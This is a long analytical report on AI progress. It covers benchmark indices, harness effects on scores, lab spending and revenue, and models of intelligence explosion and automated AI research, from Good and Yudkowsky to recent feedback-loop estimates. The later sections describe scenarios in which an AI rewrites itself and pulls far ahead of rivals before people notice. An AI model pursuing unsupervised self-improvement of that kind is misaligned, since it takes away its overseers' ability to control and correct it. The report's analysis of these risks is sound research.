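Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $3.26 per task, about 60 per cent more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 6 points higher on Artificial Analysis's own index. Some of the improvement therefore came with a higher running cost, as Ord would expect. But Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task for the same score as Astra, so a given level of ability can become much cheaper when another developer finds a more economical method.

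More inference compute alone is unlikely to explain two years of progress. Cunningham and colleagues use older work on the trade-off between training and inference to estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. At that rate, gaining 15 points through inference alone would take about 10 to 90 times as much compute per task, and repeating the gain in a second year would require multiplying compute by that much again. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. The estimate fits a one-time jump from longer reasoning better than a steady rise driven entirely by inference.

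A measure that left out reasoning would help separate these causes. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4. The perplexity of a pretrained model measures how well it predicts text before reinforcement learning and without reasoning, so it would show how much pretraining itself was still improving. Companies could compare their figures only if they tested their models on the same text and allowed for differences in how they split it into tokens.

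### Marcus and GPT-5

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, saw GPT-5 as evidence that his doubts were justified. The model had arrived later than many people expected, improved only modestly on its competitors and still made elementary mistakes. He concluded that making language models larger would not lead to general intelligence and that the field needed different methods.

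The ECI helps explain why GPT-5 disappointed people. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 3 points more than o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line, but people who had followed the releases in between saw a small step.

Later models are strong evidence against the view that progress was running out. The ECI record rose about 16 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, compared with 24 points in the previous 29 months. They count less clearly against Marcus's claim about scale, because developers achieved much of this gain with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as larger models. Testing his view that language models generalise poorly outside familiar problems also requires other evidence, because the measures that accelerated rely so heavily on mathematics and programming.

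### Saturated tests and changed harnesses

Individual benchmarks can exaggerate or hide progress in ways that an index only partly corrects. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent for the new model, so the next model can gain at most 2 points, however much better it is. The two scores also come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

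Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, are hard to compare because they depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got this result with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. A chart that used the standard harness for earlier models and the other one for Astra would show 37 points of progress that came from the harness.

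Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, so scores can be used to measure progress only if they come from the same edition. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 in September 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported 65 for its successor in November. If both scores came from the same edition, a gain of 12 points in two months would be extraordinarily fast.

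## What the spending of the 2020s has bought in prices, revenue and output

Benchmark scores are not measured in money, so they cannot show whether a better model was worth its cost. The financial return on AI compares what companies and investors spend on it with what they earn from it. This can differ from the technical return, which is the gain in what AI systems can do for a given amount of research. A laboratory could make great technical progress and still lose money because its competitors progressed just as fast, or make little progress and grow rich because customers were only starting to use its existing technology.

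### Investment and capital spending

Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Tech Jack Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives the report's total as $581.7 billion. The data cover mergers and acquisitions, public offerings, minority stakes, and private investments of more than $1.5 million in AI companies, according to Our World in Data.

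| Year | All corporate investment, $ billion | Private investment only, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 15 | – |
| 2018 | about 63 | – |
| 2024 | about 253 | about 152 |
| 2025 | 582 | 345 |

Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports that the total has grown roughly 40-fold since 2013, which gives the 2013 figure. The 2018 figure comes from a similar count that Hernandez and Brown cited. The 2024 figures follow from the 2025 growth rates.

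If corporate investment in AI grew steadily from 2013 to 2025, the cumulative total would be about $2.2 trillion. American federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988 came to about $3 billion at today's prices. Research funding grew less than these sums suggest, because the corporate total includes takeovers, which pay a company's former owners and don't by themselves fund research.

Capital spending by the largest technology companies is a separate series. It covers chips, data centres and their power and cooling equipment, but also assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025. After they reported first-quarter results in 2026, their plans for that year totalled as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.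 The next table combines spending figures from a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, with later plans from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

| Company | Spent January–September 2026, $ billion | Plan for 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 176 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 132 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 106 | 175 |
| Meta | 83 | 150 |
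| Together | 497 | 745 |

Over those nine months, the companies generated $498 billion in cash from their businesses and invested almost exactly that much. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after investing. Some of the increase in investment reflects higher prices, since Meta raised its budget partly because components had become more expensive.

Adding this series to corporate investment would count some money twice. AI start-ups use the money they raise to rent computers from cloud companies, which have to build data centres to provide them. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon, one of its investors.

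### Research and the cost of serving customers

Only research spending is an input to technical progress, and it is a small part of these totals. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the blogger Ed Zitron obtained audited documents, which the *Financial Times* verified. According to RTTNews, they show that OpenAI's research and development costs rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025.

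OpenAI spent about $7.5 billion on serving customers in 2025, an estimate that combines figures from two newsletter articles by Cape Fear Advisors. *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion for this purpose, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of the cost at about 81 per cent. Research cost OpenAI about two and a half times as much as serving customers.

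Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Even if all of that had gone to research, the two laboratories' research would have cost less than 8 per cent of what the four big companies invested in fixed assets that year. Those companies also do AI research, but their capital spending is a poor measure of research effort because much of their equipment serves customers and most of it will run for several years.

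Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used Anthropic's IPO prospectus to estimate how the company divides its spending on computing.

| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
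| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |

Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the computing bill in 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. The research row is a little too broad because it includes Anthropic staff's everyday use of Claude.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Customers have benefited most clearly from falling prices. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's survey, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This is a 286-fold reduction, or about 19-fold a year.

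Other levels of ability became cheaper at very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The price fell almost 32-fold a year for the highest levels of performance and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar pattern in image recognition, where better algorithms saved the most compute at accuracies that older methods could barely reach. The price of an ability may therefore fall fastest while the ability is new.

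These are prices, which can move differently from costs. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic earned $1.14 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and a year later it earned $6.84. If its prices had fallen as fast as its costs, this ratio would have stayed the same. Part of the increase came from Anthropic having more demand than its computers could serve, so it could keep them busy. Price cuts can also reflect competition or cheaper chips instead of better algorithms, so a fall in price is only a rough guide to research progress.

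### The price of a finished task

Someone who wants a working program cares about the price of the whole task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If the token price falls tenfold but a newer model writes twenty times as many tokens while reasoning, the task costs twice as much.

Gundlach and colleagues find that running the hardest benchmarks on leading models has become more expensive, even though a given level of performance has become cheaper to reach. On some benchmarks, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. A gain made this way is a smaller practical advance than the same gain at constant cost.

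It is harder to establish whether the typical task has become cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Zhu, multiplies each model's posted price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts statistically for differences in quality. The resulting index rises by roughly a third a year from April 2025. However, the interval around this estimate runs from roughly halving each year to more than doubling, so the price may have risen or fallen.

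The uncertainty comes largely from missing data. Zhu applied token counts from August 2026 to earlier months, so two-thirds of the observations use a count taken after their date. The prices per task also cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their ability between April 2025 and July 2026. Companies publish their prices per token, but researchers have to measure token use repeatedly for each model.

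Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency. These reductions are much smaller than the falls in token prices at fixed performance, but the newer models are also more capable.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

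The revenue figures in Anthropic's prospectus are more authoritative than any for OpenAI. The table takes OpenAI's 2024 figures from Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, where Zitron published the leaked accounts, its 2025 figures from Fortune (2026), and its later figures from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

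| Company and period | Revenue, $ billion | Operating loss, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 8.8 | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 10.9 | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.4 | 3.0 | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 8.1 | Company filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 0.7 | Company filing |
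| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 0.6 | Company filing |

Operating losses are a better guide to spending than net losses. Anthropic's net loss reached $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but an accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

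OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not strictly comparable because the companies have historically calculated revenue differently (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Anthropic's figure includes the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude, and Anthropic records that share as a sales expense.

Run rates need even more caution, because they scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year and so exceed actual revenue whenever a company is growing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for that year.

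*OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reported run rate was also revised, from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. According to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026), the run rate had not grown in two months, and the company's quarterly performance was almost 20 per cent below its own projections.

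The laboratories' financial returns have differed widely. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone was more than twice that.

The cloud companies' returns are harder to calculate. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Google Cloud's revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier and Amazon's cloud revenue was 39 per cent higher. Their combined quarterly revenue had risen by about $28 billion, equivalent to $114 billion a year. Alphabet and Amazon invested $308 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But cloud revenue includes ordinary computing services, as well as payments from AI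 laboratories that are spending investors' money. Not all of it is profit, and data centres still under construction earn nothing yet.

### Use and output

Estimates of how widely businesses use AI depend on the survey. Stanford HAI puts adoption at 88 per cent of organisations and nearly 53 per cent of the population. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that adoption among American firms, as measured by a US Census Bureau survey question, had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Both results can be right, because most American firms are small and a large company counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI.

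Effects on profits have spread more slowly than use. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Because this figure counts firms, it would not change if the effect doubled at every company that already reported one.

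Software development is a more direct measure of output. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

The extra code may have been useful even though releases rose less than coding activity, because programmers also have to plan, review and test. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, which matches a 180 per cent increase. The time needed per release falls from 1 to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 0.77, so the same team can produce 30 per cent more releases. Further speedups in writing code would help less and less. Even if writing code took no time, output would be only 56 per cent above its original level.

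The lack of downloads is a bigger problem for predictions of large economic gains. More programs add little value if nobody wants them, although people may take time to adopt new software.

### Weak output as evidence of diminishing returns

Such figures mostly measure how quickly businesses can use what research has produced, so they are weak evidence that AI research now yields less than it did. If 78 per cent of firms do not use AI, a better model cannot raise those firms' output. Similarly, in the software example, a steadily improving tool would have a shrinking effect on releases until developers also found faster ways to review and test code.

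Company earnings also leave out the benefits people get from free products. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. The rest may benefit a great deal, and Stanford HAI cites early estimates that the value of generative AI to consumers has grown substantially. But free use adds little to revenue or measured economic output.

An improvement can even reduce a seller's income. Google answers many searches with text written by its Gemini model. Its search revenue grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter, down from 17 per cent in the second, and Google admitted that advertising growth had eased because people were reading the generated answers instead of the pages of links. Users presumably find the answers convenient, but their benefit shows up in Google's accounts as slower growth.

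Weak output is better evidence about the financial return on AI than about the technical return, because investors need customers who benefit enough to pay. It would also be evidence of a lower technical return if it showed that benchmarks overstate what models can do. To test that, researchers would have to compare models of different ability on the same real work, which national adoption surveys do not do.

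### Revenue growth as evidence against them

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while its computing bill for research grew about fivefold. Dividing these growth rates, as in the naive method for estimating r, gives 1.65, which would suggest that research output is growing faster than the effort behind it. But the calculation treats revenue as a measure of technology, and revenue can grow for many other reasons.

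The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Financial Express. Some came because the models had improved, but others may have needed time to approve a purchase or to learn what an existing model could do. Sales could therefore keep growing for years after research had stalled. The ECI has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, with no surge to match Anthropic's in 2026.

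Revenue also depends on how a company's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, although its models had not become worse. Zvi attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, yet Anthropic had much higher revenue that quarter, partly because it was popular with programmers. If every laboratory improved at the same pace, competition could force them to pass most of the benefit to customers through lower prices. At the October 2024 price, a company selling text at GPT-3.5's level would have had to sell 286 times as many tokens as in 2022 to earn the same revenue.

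Timing distorts the figures too, because Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when demand surged and capacity was largely fixed. The Business Times reports that the ratio fell in the third quarter, with an additional $5 billion in computing costs. If that means $5 billion more than in the second quarter, the ratio fell to about $1.60. Both changes depend on when the company ordered its machines, so they are weak evidence about research.

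Anthropic is now betting that demand will grow much further. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Its annualised third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must honour most of these contracts even if it doesn't use the machines. If demand fell short, Anthropic's financial return could collapse even if its models kept improving at the same rate.

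## Claims of accelerating returns, and AI that does AI research

Some writers go further than Anthropic's bet on growing demand and claim that AI progress will speed up because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. If they are right, falling research productivity in other fields is a poor guide to AI's future, since those fields relied on people to do the research.

### Good's argument

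The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

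Good's argument leaves out how much better each new machine would be, so his premise is consistent with both exponential growth and growth that levels off. If every generation improved by 10 per cent, growth would be exponential. If the first machine improved on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the one after by 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine would still design a better one, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the starting point.

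### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made a broader claim about technology in general, that progress speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He argued that any single method eventually reaches its limits, as he expected shrinking transistors to do by 2019, but that people then switch to another. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling every decade would give about 15,000 years, but his figure is higher because he expected the doublings to come faster over time.

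His main evidence was the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil explained the pattern with a simple model:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

- V is computing speed per dollar.
- W is knowledge of how to build computers.
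- N is spending on computation.
- c₁ and c₂ are constants.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's later book, derives that knowledge grows exponentially if spending is constant. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil expected more spending because he thought better price-performance attracts more resources, a reason he also gives in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*.

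The acceleration in this model therefore comes entirely from growing investment. Each calculation adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people already know, so returns per calculation are constant. Returns per dollar rise because calculations become cheaper. In the Jones equation, with computation as the effort, β, λ and r all equal 1.

The data on the 49 machines can't be used to test that assumption, because the chart shows the results of research but not the effort that went into it. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind a steady growth rate in chips rose 18-fold. The doubling time doesn't seem to have kept shrinking either. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies a doubling about every 11 months by the early 2020s, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk found that American computing power doubled about every two years, almost entirely because of falling prices. The two series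 measure different things, but the gap is large.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil accepted that cheap hardware was necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. He expected researchers to get the software largely by scanning the human brain and copying its design. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that understanding the brain gets harder as scientists learn more, because closer study reveals more variation. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their name for this, the "complexity brake".

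Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be more complex than the genome that specifies it, and that much of the brain repeats the same patterns. This limits how much there is to learn about the design, but it does not show how fast researchers can learn it.

The dispute mattered less for AI than either side expected. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes to the software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Language models are closest to the third. Their developers made rapid progress without a detailed theory of the brain, so a complexity brake in neuroscience did not slow AI. AI research could still have its own complexity brake, which would appear in the Jones equation as a β above 0.

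François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a more general objection in 2017. Science already improves itself, because each discovery helps scientists make others, but he argued that it advances only linearly even though the effort behind it grows exponentially. Whether progress looks linear depends on the unit of measurement, as with the ECI and the time horizon.

Chollet's pattern, in which linear progress requires exponentially growing effort, could sustain itself if machines supply the effort. If each additional point of ability lets machines do a fixed percentage more research, a linear rise in ability produces exponential growth in effort. That growth can sustain the linear rise if the percentage is large enough. Whether science has advanced linearly so far doesn't tell us whether the percentage is that large.

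The writer Ramez Naam used a numerical example to argue that progress would slow down. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Taken literally, this rule would also have stopped the team from building a machine more intelligent than itself. The rule works better when applied to how long design takes. A machine twice as intelligent as the last is four times as hard to design, so a designer that works twice as fast needs twice as long. Each doubling of intelligence then takes twice as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of 0.5.

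### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built on Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in better hardware and algorithms for itself. He compared this return to k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile goes on to produce.

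In the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, the neutron multiplication factor, k, reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi shut the pile down. It doubled this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, with the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applied this distinction to AI, contrasting a program that gets quick returns by rewriting its own code with one that has to wait for new chip factories.

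He described what might happen at different values of k:

- If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Suppose that an amount of work w improves an AI's performance by the natural logarithm of w. With w at 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work and trying again gives 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. No single system matters much, because each does only a small share of the world's research.
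- If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, one system could improve far beyond its rivals before anyone built another chip factory.

Yudkowsky favoured the last view. He argued that people had achieved all their compound growth without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware in these ways. He also argued from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about research because natural selection does not work as engineers do. His more lasting contribution was his call for formal models with testable assumptions.

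The approach also exposes a gap in Kurzweil's forecast. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's account of asking Kurzweil why his curve followed the same trend even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. If those computers were doing the research, there would be no obvious reason to expect the old trend to continue.

### The feedback condition

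Cunningham and colleagues present a formal model of this kind, separating two events that Good had treated as one. The first is AI research becoming automatable, which means that AI systems can do it as well as people at the same cost. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's abilities keep growing faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation need not lead to self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than AI systems' ability to find them.

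Their condition for acceleration multiplies three responses around a loop:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to ability) × (response of ability to efficiency) > 1

The first term is r. The second is the proportional rise in research effort when AI systems gain one ECI point. The third is the number of ECI points gained for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. If the product of the three terms exceeds 1, an improvement in efficiency leads to a further improvement larger than the first.

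Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of 1 for r. For the third term they use 6.5, the slope between the ECI and training compute, because they assume that better algorithms raise ability exactly as more compute would. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

If r is 1, acceleration sustains itself only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, ECI points, so the threshold is an increase in research effort of about 15 per cent per point.

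### How far below the threshold

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its programming tool. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

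A product below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If outside inputs grow at a steady rate and the responses stay constant, a product of 0.56 eventually makes efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, because 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. But growth would fade if those inputs stopped growing.

The table shows how much r depends on the estimates used. The more recent estimate of efficiency growth, for example, gives an r of 2.1.

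| Gain in productivity over 16 ECI points | Product if r = 1 | Product if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4-fold, but only for staff, who account for a third of research costs | 0.19 | 0.39 |

One of the combinations exceeds 1, so the conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends partly on the older estimate of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues had reason to use that estimate, since their figures for staff and chips also mostly predate the rise of coding agents. If research effort has grown faster since then, r is lower than 2.1.

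The last row includes computers as well as people as inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI's effect on research output is usually smaller than its effect on the tasks people do. If staff account for a third of research costs, and costs reflect what each input contributes, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. This correction alone could outweigh the higher r.

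But averaging over 16 points may hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the product for those points would be 1.1 even with r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### The weakest input

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence about the second term, the response of research effort to ability. They consider the third term the best measured, but Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale cast doubt on the assumption that better algorithms act just like more compute.

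There is another way to estimate the second term, which avoids asking researchers how productive they feel. It treats one ECI point as equivalent to a certain increase in inference compute, then multiplies that increase by inference's share of research spending:

response of research effort = γ × (inference's share of research spending)

Older studies suggest a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If r is 1, a γ of 0.3 meets the threshold only if a laboratory spends more than half of its research budget on running AI systems. With a γ of 0.15, even the whole budget would not be quite enough. If r is 2.1, the required share falls to about a quarter for a γ of 0.3 and about half for a γ of 0.15.

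No company has published this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting point matters because a 100-fold rise could take the fraction from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.3 to 30 per cent.

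### What AI adds to researchers' work

The most rigorous study of AI's effect on programmers is METR's 2025 trial, in which Becker and colleagues randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This is a strong reason to distrust self-reported gains. However, the trial tested the tools of early 2025 on people working on software they knew well, so it is not a good estimate of what current systems do.

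Later figures are much higher and mostly self-reported. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold self-reported estimate from Anthropic's staff "very likely to be an overestimate". In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Favaro and Clark of Anthropic report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This figure is counted rather than self-reported, but lines of code are a poor measure of research output, and programmers elsewhere produced far more code without a matching rise in finished software.

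Favaro and Clark also compared human researchers' decisions with Claude's in the same situations. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is closer to the core of research than writing code, so this is some of the more relevant evidence that the loop is strengthening, although Anthropic conducted the comparison itself.

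In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The company has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. These results are compatible because, by the arithmetic above, even a true fourfold gain for staff would raise research effort by only about 60 per cent, and a system can lead many routine projects without producing the advances that matter most.

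OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that, again by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system saves researchers time, but its output still depends on how much time they have to direct it.

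Naam used OpenAI's results to argue the opposite in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads them as showing flat performance on the company's real research tasks. Such tasks are closer to the second term of the condition than general benchmarks are, so a lack of progress on them would be important. It would not show that AI contributes nothing, because a system can speed up parts of a project even if it fails at whole projects.

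### Whether the trend would reveal a loop

The ECI has risen steadily since late 2024, which might seem to rule out a self-sustaining loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why it does not. His model compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder:

R = χ · a / σ

- a is the gain in research productivity that a more capable AI could provide.
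- χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and the other steps needed to produce a new model.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress becomes harder.

Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. In this model, extra research spending can produce rapid progress without changing R, because it speeds up both the feedback and the rise in difficulty.

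The length of the cycle limits how quickly amplification can appear, because even with very fast research an improvement grows at most R-fold per cycle. If a new generation takes six months, an R of 1.5 gives growth of 125 per cent a year, but an R of 1.05 gives only about 10 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold well before anyone noticed.

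Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories keeps 0.6 of an improvement's strength within its own feedback loop and gains 0.5 from the other laboratory. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would, because their combined R is 1.1. Anthropic's figures could therefore be correct for Anthropic but understate the feedback across the industry.

Burtsev also shows that acceleration can be temporary. If a research approach has a limit, σ rises steeply as progress nears that limit, and R eventually falls below 1. The loop could then restart only if someone found a new approach or made the feedback stronger.

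### Can AI researchers do without more computers?

The most direct route to acceleration is through software alone, which Eth and Davidson (2025) argue is a serious possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Once AI systems can do all the work of human researchers, better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would then improve the algorithms further. Progress could accelerate without more chips if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, stayed above 1. Most central estimates of r for particular kinds of software are above 1, but they are uncertain and come from periods when researchers also had growing computing power.

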